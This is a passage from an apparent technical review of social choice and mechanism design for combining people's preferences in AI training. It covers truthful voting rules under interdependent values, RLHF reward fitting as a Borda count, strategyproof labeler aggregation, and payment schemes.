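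| θ1 | θ2 | Worth of Permissive to user 1 | Worth of Permissive to user 2 | Who prefers Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Both |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 | User 1 only |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Both |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.15 | User 2 only |
| −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.55 | −0.05 | Neither |

If two points differ only in one user's signal, and that user prefers the same policy at both, then an ex post truthful rule must choose the same policy at both. Otherwise, the user could always get the policy she prefers by reporting whichever signal leads to it.

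The rule is therefore constant within each region, because nobody's preference changes there and we can get from any point to any other by changing one signal at a time in small steps.

The regions are also tied to each other. Between (−0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.7) only user 2's signal changes, and he prefers the Permissive policy at both points. User 1, however, switches from Cautious to Permissive. The rule must therefore choose the same policy where only user 2 wants the Permissive one as where both do. The points (0.3, −0.3) and (0.7, −0.3) tie in the other region of disagreement in the same way, with the users' roles reversed. Finally, between (−0.3, 0.3) and (−0.7, 0.3) only user 1's signal changes. She prefers the Cautious policy at both points, while user 2 switches to it. So the rule must choose the same policy when both users want the Permissive one as when both want the Cautious one.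 (A similar argument covers the points on the lines themselves.)

The argument works only if, at some step, one user's signal changes another user's mind but not her own. This cannot happen at β = 0, because user 2's signal cannot change user 1's preference, or at β = 1, because the two lines coincide and the users always change their minds together. In both cases, the rule that selects the Permissive policy only when both users favour it is ex post truthful.

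The step exists for every β strictly between 0 and 1. At β = 0.01, if θ1 = −0.005 and θ2 rises from 0.3 to 0.6, user 1's value for the Permissive policy rises from −0.002 to 0.001, while user 2 prefers that policy throughout. At β = 0.99, if θ1 = −0.5 and θ2 rises from 0.50 to 0.51, user 1 again switches to the Permissive policy and user 2 again prefers it throughout. If all signals are equally likely, the users disagree in a fraction (1 − β)/2 of cases. That is a quarter of cases at β = 1/2 and half a per cent at β = 0.99, which is still enough disagreement to leave only constant rules.

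Payments worked because they could remove one of the two ingredients. If the developer charges user *i* βθj whenever the Permissive policy wins, her net value from that policy is θi, as under private values. If the developer instead pays each user *i* (1 − β)θj, as in the previous section, both users' net value is θ1 + θ2, as under common values.

### Any number of people and options

The general theorem covers any number of people, any finite number of options, and signals that vary continuously in one or more dimensions. It looks at ties, meaning combinations of signals at which somebody is indifferent between two options *a* and *b*. Write *vi* for how much more *a* is worth to person *i* than *b*. Feng and colleagues require that at every tie there be an indifferent person *i* and another person *j* who meet two conditions:

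- Local interdependence: a slight change in *j*'s signal would end *i*'s indifference. In symbols, the gradient of *vi* with respect to *j*'s signal is not zero.
- Local heterogeneity: either *j* is not indifferent, or the gradients of *vi* and *vj* with respect to all the signals point in different directions, so that some nearby signals would make *i* and *j* disagree.

If both conditions hold at every tie, and a slight change in a person's own signal always ends her indifference, then a deterministic rule can be ex post truthful only if it is constant (except perhaps at the edge of the range of signals). In the running example, only the tie at the centre of the square, where both users are indifferent, needs checking with gradients. The gradients there are (1, β) for user 1 and (β, 1) for user 2, which point in the same direction only when β = 1.

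These conditions are weak, because they apply only at ties and exclude only exact equalities. One pair of people is enough at each tie, and the pair can vary between ties. Feng and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which each party votes as a bloc. The theorem still applies if preferences are interdependent and differ between the parties. The same is true of an AI consultation in which the public falls into a few like-minded camps. The theorem also holds if people can misreport their signals only slightly, so a developer could not avoid it by catching large lies.

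The theorem also covers models in which people's signals simply add up, which were an exception to the 2006 theorem of Jehiel and colleagues.

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2021), in *Restricted environments and incentive compatibility in interdependent values models*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that signals are continuous. Their condition, called knitness, concerns how far a truthful rule's choice at one point constrains its choices at other points. Suppose a rule selects the Permissive policy at (−0.3, 0.7) and the Cautious policy at (−0.7, 0.3). If user 2's signal falls from 0.7 to 0.3 at the first point, he still prefers the Permissive policy, so the rule must keep it. If user 1's signal rises from −0.7 to −0.3 at the second point, she still prefers the Cautious policy, so the rule must keep that. Both changes lead to (−0.3, 0.3), where the rule cannot choose both policies,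 so no truthful rule can make both of the original choices.

An environment is knit if any two different choices at different points collide like this after some series of such changes. Barberà and colleagues prove that only constant rules are ex post truthful in a knit environment if people are never indifferent. If people can be indifferent, the result needs a further technical condition on the rule. When there are only two options, every environment that is not knit has an ex post truthful rule that responds to reports. Environments with private values are never knit, which is why the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem can allow dictatorship.

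The condition of Feng and colleagues is easier to check, but with two options, knitness gives the exact boundary. Barberà and colleagues show how fine that boundary is with two examples of juries whose members share information before voting. The possible signals are the same in both, but preferences vary with them differently, so only constant rules are truthful in one example, while jurors can vote honestly under a quota in the other.

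### Leaving the decision to one person

Dictatorship is truthful under private values, because the dictator gets what she asks for. It fails once values are interdependent. Suppose user 1 decides alone at β = 1/2, with θ1 = 0.2 and θ2 = −0.6. She picks the Permissive policy based on her own information, but it is worth −0.1 to her given both signals, so she would regret the choice once she learned user 2's signal.

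Asking user 2 as well, and then choosing what is best for user 1, gives user 2 a reason to exaggerate. If θ1 = 0.4 and θ2 = −0.6, the Permissive policy is worth 0.1 to user 1 and −0.4 to user 2. By reporting −1, user 2 makes the policy look worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to user 1, and so gets the Cautious policy instead. A company that consults the public but keeps the final decision is in much the same position as user 1 if its interests differ from those of the people it asks.

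### Coarse signals

Feng and colleagues' theorem assumes that signals vary continuously. If signals take only a few values, honest reporting may be possible. Suppose that in the running example at β = 1/2, each user has seen harm (−1), neither (0) or benefit (1), and the developer chooses the Permissive policy if the reports add up to more than zero. This rule is ex post truthful. A user who has seen neither wants the policy that the other user's evidence supports, and she gets it by reporting honestly. If one user has seen benefit and the other harm, the developer chooses the Cautious policy. The user who has seen benefit would prefer the Permissive policy, but he cannot report anything higher than 1.

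This no longer holds on a slightly finer scale, where the possible signals are −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. At (0.9, −0.3), both users prefer the Permissive policy. At (0.3, −0.3), only user 1 still prefers it, and only her signal has changed, so a truthful rule must make the same choice as before. At (0.3, −0.9), both users prefer the Cautious policy. Only user 2's signal has changed from the previous case, and he already preferred the Cautious policy, so the choice must again stay the same. Checking the remaining combinations the same way shows that only constant rules are truthful.

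The exception requires people's knowledge to be coarse, and a coarse ballot does not make it so. If a consultation offers only "agree" and "disagree" but participants know more than that about the assistant's benefits and harms, they must still decide which button to press, and learning what others know may still make them regret the choice. By the revelation principle, no ballot can achieve more in equilibrium than direct reports of the signals. The exception might fit a narrow question of fact, such as whether the assistant has ever given someone a wrong dose, but it hardly fits what a nurse knows from years of experience with patients who look things up.

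Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, work out how coarse signals must be for a mechanism with payments to meet the stricter standard of strategyproofness. In their main example, two buyers compete for an object worth θi + βθj to buyer *i*, where each buyer's signal θ is one of 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. To treat two neighbouring signals of buyer *i* differently, the seller needs a price that *i* would accept with the higher signal even if the other buyer's signal were 0, and refuse with the lower signal even if the other buyer's were 1. If θi is the higher signal, the object is worth at least θi with that signal and at most θi − 1/K + β with the lower one, so such a price exists only if βK ≤ 1. This allows at most three possible signals at β = 1/2 and eleven at β = 0.1.

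Coarse signals can also make honest voting possible among more than two options. *Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) studies an odd number of voters choosing a setting on a line, such as how frank an AI's medical answers should be, from −1 (most guarded) to 1 (frankest). Each voter has a signal of either −1 or 1. Her ideal setting is γ times her own signal plus (1 − γ) times the average of everyone else's. At γ = 1 values are private, and a lower γ gives more weight to others' signals. Gershkov and colleagues prove that an ex post truthful rule can always select the Condorcet winner, the option that would beat every other in a two-way majority vote if all signals were public.

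In an example with five voters and γ = 0.4, the available settings are −1, 0 and 1. Three voters have the signal 1 and two have −1. The majority's ideal setting is 0.4, so the middle setting, 0, wins. The other two voters' ideal is −0.1, so they also prefer 0. If one of them falsely reported 1, the majority's ideal would appear to be 0.7 and the frankest setting, 1, would win, which is worse for her. The majority voters have no reason to lie because they already get their favourite of the three settings. With only two possible signals, no voter can overstate her evidence by reporting a more extreme one.

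Gershkov and colleagues also describe a procedure that finds this winner by ordinary voting. At each stage people vote between the two most extreme settings still in the running, the organiser announces the tally, and the loser drops out. The first tally shows how much evidence there is on each side, and voters adjust their ideals before the next vote. With these five voters, the procedure can miss the Condorcet winner if the organiser announces only which setting won each round. It can also fail if people accept or reject the settings one at a time, as most continental European parliaments do, because they must then commit before they have learned enough. Under private values, neither change would matter as long as voting began at an extreme. An organiser who wants people to learn from each other during a consultation therefore has a reason to publish full counts between rounds.

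The proof assumes that everyone gives others' evidence the same weight, and it may fail if people with the same signal weigh it differently. It also depends on signals having only two possible values. Suppose instead that signals can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, any setting is possible, and five voters have signals of −1, −0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The median voter's ideal, 0.11, is the Condorcet winner. The voter whose signal is 0.7 has an ideal of 0.16. If she reports 1, the median voter's apparent ideal rises to 0.155, which is almost exactly her own ideal.

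For such signals, Gershkov and colleagues prove that no ex post truthful rule always selects the Condorcet winner unless values are purely private or purely common. No Bayesian truthful rule does so either when signals are independent and each voter's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal.

A less ambitious rule is Bayesian truthful. The developer chooses the setting that the median voter would expect to want if she knew only that half of the others' signals lay below hers and half above. If signals are uniformly distributed, this is 0.7 times the median signal, or 0.35 for these five voters. Because the rule makes little use of what voters know, the result is far from the 0.11 that the median voter would have wanted had she known how strong the evidence of harm was.

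### Lotteries and personal settings

A lottery does not help with two options. Each user simply wants the highest possible chance of her preferred policy, so the proof goes through as before. With three options, Feng and colleagues construct a lottery that is ex post truthful. In terms of the running example at β = 1/2, add a policy of refusing all questions about medicines, which is worth −1 to both users whatever their signals. The developer then draws the policy with these probabilities:

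- Permissive: (4 + 2θ1 + 2θ2)/11
- Refusal: (θ1² + θ1θ2 + θ2²)/11
- Cautious: the rest

The threat of refusal takes the place of a payment. Suppose θ1 = 0.5 and θ2 = −0.6, and user 1 considers reporting 1. This would raise the chance of the Permissive policy by 1/11, which would add 0.2/11 to her expected payoff. But it would also raise the chance of refusal by 0.45/11, which would lower her expected payoff by 0.45/11. In general, her expected payoff from reporting *r* changes at the rate 2(θ1 − *r*)/11, so it is highest at *r* = θ1.

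To get truthful reports, the developer must sometimes impose the policy that everybody likes least. Even if both signals are 1 and both users would be delighted with the Permissive policy, refusal still has a probability of 3/11, or 27%. The formula also depends on β, which the developer would have to know. A company could in principle randomise its assistant's rules, but it would have trouble explaining to the public why it had adopted a rule that nobody wanted.

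A more practical exception arises when people care only about their own share. Suppose each user has their own copy of the assistant and does not care how the other user's copy behaves. The developer can ask both users for their signals and give each user the policy that is best for them given both signals. At θ1 = 0.2 and θ2 = −0.6, user 1 gets the Cautious policy and avoids the regret she would have had as a dictator. User 2's report affects user 1's copy, but he has no stake in that copy and so no reason to lie. User 1's own report also affects her copy, and she gets the right policy by reporting honestly.

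This works because one user's setting takes nothing from anyone else. When people compete for scarce things, truthful rules can still respond to reports, but they have to give up some other desirable property. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Che, Kim and Kojima that no such rule is efficient when each person must receive exactly one house. The impossibility can also return when people care about what others get, as students do when they want rooms near their friends. The exception therefore suits decisions about an assistant's tone or response length better than decisions about what it tells other people's teenagers.

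### How much lying the theorem implies

A rule fails the ex post standard if one person could gain by lying, by however little, at one combination of signals. The theorem does not show that lies would be common, large or harmful. For example, one rule chooses the Permissive policy when the two reports add up to more than zero. When the users agree, this rule gives them both what they want. When they disagree, the one who loses could have won by exaggerating, but would have gained at most 1 − β. If all signals are equally likely, the users disagree in half a per cent of cases at β = 0.99, where the largest possible gain is 0.01, and in a quarter of cases at β = 1/2, where it is 0.5.

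User 1 would also have to know when to lie. If she considers all values of θ2 equally likely and expects user 2 to be honest, her best report is her signal divided by β, capped at the end of the scale. At β = 0.99 she would exaggerate by about 1%, and at β = 1/2 she would double her signal. With θ1 = 0.5 and β = 1/2, doubling raises her expected payoff from about 0.47 to 0.50. Many people would not bother with the calculation for such a small gain, and some would rather tell the truth anyway.

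Exaggeration doesn't always change the decision, either. If θ1 = 0.4 and θ2 = −0.3 and both users double their signals, the sum is still positive and the Permissive policy still wins, as it should. Exaggeration does harm when reports reach the limits of the scale, 1 and −1. If the signals are 0.9 and −0.6, doubling pushes both reports to those limits, and the developer can no longer tell which user had the stronger evidence.

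Standards that average over what others might know are also easier to meet. Feng and Wu point out that many voting rules for two options give each voter one strategy that is best on average, whatever strategies the others follow, even when values are interdependent. Feng and colleagues predict that the results of voting and deliberation will probably depend on what participants believe about each other's information. Two consultations could then ask people with the same values and evidence the same question and get different answers, because the participants in one had seen an opinion poll.

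## The private-values approach: training methods that resist misreporting

Most computer scientists who study the manipulation of AI training assume private values, which is the case β = 0 in the running example. Misreporting is then the only problem they have to solve, and they can aim for strategyproofness, which usually can't be achieved when values are interdependent. But most of them also want to avoid payments, so the limits on voting apply to their methods.

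### Reward learning as a Borda count

Developers usually fit the reward model in RLHF with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. The chance is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Each answer has one score for everyone, even when people disagree, so fitting the scores amounts to a voting rule.

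Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the rule is Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival answer. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer to a prompt any score, the best-fitting scores rank the answers in order of their Borda scores.

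At the best fit, no small change in an answer's reward can improve the predictions, so the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. Since the predicted win rate rises with the answer's reward, an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. An and Du (2026) remark in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with a Borda count even when they mean to take no position on how to combine preferences.

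The Borda count has a well-known weakness called burying, in which voters rank a strong rival below an option they like even less. Take three answers to a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller: a frank one, a guarded one and a refusal. Of 100 users, 52 prefer the frank answer, then the guarded one, then the refusal. Another 38 prefer the guarded answer, then the frank one, then the refusal. The last 10 like the refusal best and the frank answer least. If each pair comes up equally often, the Borda scores are as follows:

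| Behaviour | Frank | Guarded | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| The 38 bury the frank answer | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| The 52 also bury the guarded answer | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

When users pick honestly, 52 of the 100 prefer the frank answer to the guarded one and 90 prefer it to the refusal, so its score is the average of 0.52 and 0.90, or 0.71. The 38 users who favor the guarded answer can make it win by picking the refusal whenever they see it next to the frank answer, and five of them would be enough. If the users who favor the frank answer retaliate by picking the refusal over the guarded answer, the refusal wins, although only 10 users wanted it.

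In real training, unlike the ideal case, comparisons are scarce and the reward model has to generalise to new prompts and answers. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers keep only the majority's pick for each pair. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, misreporting by the 38 then fails, because the frank answer beats each of the others by at least 52 to 48 however the 38 report. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that the Copeland rule can be manipulated in other cases.

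### One strategic labeler

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much damage a labeler can do by misreporting her preferences. In its model, *k* labelers compare answers. An answer's value to a labeler is a weighted sum of known features, such as its frankness and length, and each labeler has her own weights. The developer gives each labeler a fixed set of answer pairs, and her picks follow the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic labeler picks as if she had different weights.

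Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for labelers with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One of these, Pessimistic Social Welfare, uses cautious estimates of the labelers' weights to find the policy with the largest total value. A single strategic labeler can make its result almost arbitrarily bad.

In a version of their example, all labelers but one care only about accurate doses, and together they value an accurate answer at 0.99. The last labeler cares only about warmth. She gets nothing from the accurate answer and 0.1 from a second answer, which is slightly warm, useless on doses and full of emoji. Nobody cares about emoji, but she picks answers as if she cared only about emoji. The method then estimates her value for the second answer at 0.995 and selects that answer. The true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and it would be even lower if the second answer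 were less warm.

The example depends on the other labelers caring very little. The model caps how strongly each person can care, and the honest labelers' combined strength of preference only just reaches that individual cap. If a hundred labelers all cared about doses as strongly as the model allows, one emoji enthusiast could not outweigh them in this way.

Strategyproof training avoids such manipulation but can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* labelers achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. With ten labelers, that is a loss of at least 90%, and more data does not help.

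The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt and several possible answers. Each of *k* labelers values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at almost 1, and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule, which by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem must either always follow one labeler or choose from at most two of the answers. If it always follows labeler 1, it does badly when her second choice is everyone else's favourite and nobody else likes her favourite, because it picks an answer worth about 1 in total over one worth almost *k*. If it chooses from at most two answers, it does badly when every labeler values those answers at almost 0.

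The bound also applies to lotteries. Suppose each labeler has a different favourite but they all have the same second choice. The second choice is worth almost *k* in total and each favourite only about 1, but a method that follows a randomly chosen labeler will never select that second choice.

Such cases may be rare in practice. The bound also assumes nothing about how the possible answers relate to each other, so a developer may do better where the choice has more structure.

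### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose uses such structure. It relies on the median, which one person cannot move towards herself by exaggerating. An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, here the set of weights that would make a labeler's picks most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own comparisons.
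2. Draw a region around each estimate that is very likely to contain the weights she is reporting. The region shrinks as she makes more comparisons.
3. Take one set of weights from each labeler's region and find the median weight for each feature separately. Collect the medians from all such combinations.
4. Rate each possible policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians. This is the pessimistic part, and it guards against errors in the estimates.
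5. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

The main assumption is that a policy can set each feature independently, so any level of frankness can go with any length or amount of humour. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the best policy for the median weights would push each feature to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its median weight. In effect, labelers would decide the direction of each feature by majority vote.

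Suppose three labelers give frankness weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.6. The median is 0.2, so the assistant becomes as frank as possible. The third labeler could report −100 without changing the median. If the developer used the average instead, which is 0.03, that labeler could reverse the decision by reporting −0.9.

With exact weights, the method is strategyproof. In practice the developer has to estimate them from noisy picks, so an honest labeler who slightly favours frankness might, by bad luck, appear to oppose it. She could reduce this risk by picking as if she felt more strongly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, she gains no more from misreporting than a constant times

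κ √((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*)

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the possible gain. The factor κ is large if her comparisons provide little evidence about some feature that a policy could change. If none of her pairs differ in humour, for example, her picks reveal nothing about whether she likes it. In most guarantees for this kind of training, the data only need to cover the features of the best policy. Here they need to cover every possible policy, because a false report could lead to any of them.

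The second guarantee limits the loss in welfare compared with the best policy. If labelers are honest, or follow some other strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, this loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from using the median instead of the average and is proportional to √(*d* log(*k*/δ)/*k*). The second comes from estimation error and is proportional to *k* √((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*), multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the best policy. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second unless each labeler also makes more comparisons. Doubling the number of labelers requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term steady. The method therefore suits a small panel of committed labelers better than a large crowd who rate a few answers each.

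The first term also requires the median weight to approach the average as the group grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this by assuming that labelers' weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, but that assumption is not quite enough. Suppose 60% of labelers mildly dislike frankness, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% like it very much, with a weight of 1. The median stays at −0.1 however many labelers there are, while the average is 0.34. The method would make the assistant as guarded as possible, even though frankness has the larger total value. The guarantee still holds if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, which a developer would have to check.

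### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how a developer should combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They also assume that people value a weighted sum of features. In their setup, an assistant faces a known mix of queries and chooses between two answers to each. They summarise any model by its impact, a list of numbers that shows how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average, compared with choosing by coin flip.

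Suppose that in half of the queries the two answers differ by one unit of frankness, and that a model picks the franker one 90% of the time. Its impact on frankness is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. Compared with a model that chooses by coin flip, it gives a user who values a unit of frankness at 3 a gain of 0.6, and one who values it at −1 a loss of 0.2. A user's welfare is the sum of the impacts, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. The impacts that models can achieve, or at least approach, form a convex shape with flat sides, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the impact space. Finding the best model for any group is therefore a linear optimisation problem, even though the effect of a model's parameters on welfare is far from linear.

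A strategyproof mechanism in this space works like a menu. The other participants' reports alone determine which impacts are available to user 1, and the mechanism must give her the one she likes best. Mechanisms with payments work similarly, except that each option has a price.

One such mechanism is a separate vote on every query. The developer uses each person's reported weights to determine which of the two answers she would choose, then settles the query by majority or another rule under which extra support for an answer never hurts it. Only the direction of her preference counts, so she gains nothing by exaggerating its strength. A false report can only switch some of her votes to the answer she likes less. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because each vote is between two answers.

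Another strategyproof mechanism is a random dictatorship, which picks one participant by lottery and follows her wishes. The lottery can be held once or repeated for each query. A single ordinary model can have the same expected impact, or come as close to it as the developer likes. If 70% of people prefer the franker answer to a certain kind of question, the model might give that answer about 70% of the time.

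Ordinary RLHF is closely related. If the training comparisons have the same mix of queries as actual use, the fitted model has the same impact as a procedure that picks a random labeler for each query and copies her choice. So when labelers' choices are not random, RLHF is a form of query-by-query voting and is strategyproof. If their choices are partly random, a labeler can gain by choosing more consistently than she honestly would.

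Burying worked in the painkiller example but fails here because the developer uses the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two given answers at the rates the scores predict. If one of the 38 buries the frank answer in that setting, the refusal beats it more often, and by her own values she loses more from this than she gains from seeing the guarded answer more often. If the developer instead trains the assistant to give the top-scoring answer, she never sees the refusal, so she loses nothing by burying the frank answer. Halpern and colleagues note that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in the assistant's behaviour, so real systems may be closer to this second case.

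Random dictatorship can also be very inefficient, because it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 users each gain 0.1 from shorter answers, while 10 each lose 1 because they need the details. Shorter answers reduce total welfare by 1, but a random dictator would choose them 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare from random dictatorship can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

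Wojtowicz and colleagues then tested how much worse off it leaves people, using real preferences from four sets of choices: who should get a kidney, where to send donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which of two chatbot answers is better. The last set, Community Alignment, had 2,387 annotators. They reduced its answers to 15 interpretable features, estimated each person's weights from that person's choices, and calculated how well off each person would be under several methods.

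Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four, because small groups with strong preferences did not face large majorities with weak ones. When people's choices were close to deterministic, it also spread welfare more evenly than the other methods. But on the chatbot data, it left some people worse off than coin flips would have. RLHF and the policy with the largest total value did too. A further method, which sets a minimum welfare for everyone, prevented such losses but reduced average welfare, mostly because meeting a few people's wishes left everyone else worse off.

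These tests measure how much performance the methods lose by being strategyproof when people are honest. Nobody in them had a reason to lie, so the tests don't show how much manipulation the methods would prevent. They also treat each person's weights as fixed, including her views on who should get a kidney, which she might well revise after talking to a transplant surgeon.

### Charging for influence

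Payments let a developer take account of how strongly people feel while still giving them a reason to be honest. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that trains one model for several groups of customers, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that describes its preferences. The company then looks for the model that maximizes the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

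Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting. Suppose a hospital values the frank answer at 1, the guarded one at 0.6 and a refusal at 0.3. If it reports 0 for the refusal, training will shift probability from refusals to answers the hospital prefers. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group values every answer above zero and prefers some to others, some misreport always beats honesty, whatever the other groups report. The proof assumes that the trained model still gives every answer some chance. When the group already values the worst answer at zero, it cannot exaggerate this way, but Sun and colleagues show that other misreports are very likely to benefit it.

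The solution is to include the training penalty when calculating the VCG payments, because a group's report also affects how far the model moves from the original. Each group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size truthfully, whatever the others report. This still holds approximately if the company measures preferences with some error. Experiments with language models confirmed that misreporting can benefit a group and that the payments remove the incentive to do it.

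Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several other proposals for payments in RLHF, including one by Park and colleagues (2024), but consider payments often impractical. Payments suit the hospitals, which already share the bill for training. A company that consults the public would have to bill the people whose answers changed the outcome, and many would refuse to take part. A supplement company could also pay far more for influence than a nurse could. The method of Sun and colleagues extends VCG, so it guarantees honest reports only under private values.

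### When the median user does not know her own ideal

The median also loses its guarantee when values are interdependent. Suppose three users are choosing how frank an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their signals are 0, 3 and 9. Each user's ideal is half her own signal plus half the average of all three signals. The average is 4, so the ideals are 2, 3.5 and 6.5. If all three report their signals and the developer picks the median, the result is 3. The middle user would have done better by reporting 3.5, her ideal.

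The developer could instead calculate each user's ideal from the reported signals and choose the median ideal, which is 3.5 if everyone is honest. But the third user could then raise the median by exaggerating her signal. This problem is behind the impossibility result of Gershkov and colleagues.

The developer might also ask people for their ideals directly, although nobody knows her own ideal without knowing the others' signals. Grüner and Kiel (2004), in *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations*, study what happens when people must report without that knowledge and the organiser takes the median or the mean of their reports. They had in mind bodies such as the council of the European Central Bank, whose members each know most about their own country.

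Under the median rule, a user's report decides the outcome only if one of the other reports is lower and the other is higher. She should therefore report what she would want in that case. If signals are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the user with signal 3 should assume that the lower signal averages 1.5 and the higher one 6.5, and so report 3.33. The other two users report 0.83 and 8.33 by the same reasoning, so the median rule selects 3.33.

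Under the mean rule, each user has only a third of the influence and exaggerates to make up for it. Suppose users can report any number and their losses grow with the square of the distance from their ideals. In equilibrium, each user then reports a number twice as far from 5, the middle of the scale, as her signal is. The three users report −5, 1 and 13, and the mean is 3. Honest reports would have given a mean of 4, the efficient setting for these losses.

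For three users, the two rules miss the efficient setting by the following squared distances on average:

| Weight of a user's own signal in her ideal | Mean rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (private values) | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 2/3 (the example above) | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 1/3 (common values) | 0 | 0.6 |

The mean rule uses everyone's information but works well only if people have little reason to exaggerate. The median rule discourages exaggeration but discards most of the information. In this example, the mean rule is better when a user's own signal makes up less than about 49% of her ideal.

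The mean rule improves if the developer limits what people can report, for instance by rejecting numbers like −5 and 13. Rosar (*Continuous decisions by a committee*, 2015) proves that with uniformly distributed signals and the best possible limits, the mean rule has higher total value than the median rule. This holds for any number of people and any degree of interdependence, including private values. So the median is not always the best choice even with private values, the assumption that favours it most. However, the developer needs to know a good deal about the distribution of people's signals to set the right limits.

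### The best reply

Researchers who assume private values can answer that a rule that isn't strategyproof may still do little harm. When the middle user reported 3.5 instead of 3, the sum of squared distances from the three ideals fell from 13.5 to 11.25, so her misreport helped the group as a whole. The median still prevented the other two users from gaining by exaggerating their signals.

They can also define a preference as what a person wants given what she knows now. The three users would then state the ideals they expect to have, which are 1.67, 3.67 and 7.67 if they assume the others' signals average 5. The median is 3.67, close to the middle user's true ideal of 3.5. If the others answer this way, a more strategic report could reduce her expected squared distance from her ideal by only about 6%. A developer might accept this small incentive to misreport in return for protection against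 someone like the labeler with the emoji.

This reply is convincing when people would change their minds only slightly if they knew more, but much weaker when one person knows something important. Suppose three labelers have signals of 0.2, 0.3 and −2 about the value of frank answers, and each one's true weight is half her own signal plus half the average. The average is −0.5, so the true weights are −0.15, −0.1 and −1.25, and all three would want a guarded assistant if they shared what they know. But if each reports only her own signal, the median is 0.2 and the assistant becomes as frank as possible. A majority vote on each query would give the same result.

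Nobody lied in this example, so a method that only resists lying could not have prevented the mistake. Defenders of the private-values approach can still reply that informing people is a separate step, which the developer should take before asking for their preferences. The third labeler would then have to tell the others what she knows, and she has an incentive to do so here because they would all agree with her. If they still disagreed after hearing her evidence, she might be tempted to exaggerate it.

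## The weaker-guarantees approach: when near-truthful reporting is attainable

Some researchers leave interdependence out of their models by assuming private values, while others keep it and accept weaker guarantees. The impossibility theorems rule out mechanisms that are exactly efficient or that make honesty best under every belief, and they assume that payments cannot wait until people see how the decision turned out. A company may accept honesty on average, or a mechanism that loses a known share of the total value. How much it helps to relax these conditions depends on the setting, so two cases will serve as tests: a single consultation of about a thousand people on an assistant's rules, and the ratings that millions of users continually give an assistant.

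### Bets on what others will report

Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem on efficiency assumes that people's signals are statistically independent. When signals are correlated, what a person has seen affects what she expects others to report, so the bets she would accept reveal her signal. Suppose each of two users has seen either benefit or harm from frank medical answers, and thinks the other has seen the same with probability 2/3. The developer attaches a bet to each report. A user who reports harm receives 1 if the other also reports harm, and pays 2 if the other reports benefit. The bet for reporting benefit is the same, with benefit and harm swapped.

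An honest user breaks even on average, since 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. A user who lies agrees with the other only a third of the time, so she loses 1 on average. Lying is therefore not worthwhile if it would gain her less than 1 through the decision, and the developer can deter more profitable lies by raising the stakes. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, used this idea to show that, under the right conditions, a seller can earn as much on average from an auction as if he knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

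Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, state the main condition. A user's beliefs about the others given one signal must not be a weighted average of her beliefs given other signals. Otherwise, a bet that lost money with each of the other signals would also lose money with this one, and an honest user with this signal could not break even. The condition allows users to have more than one kind of information, and Zik, in *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities*, notes that correlation makes approximate efficiency possible even when signals have several dimensions.

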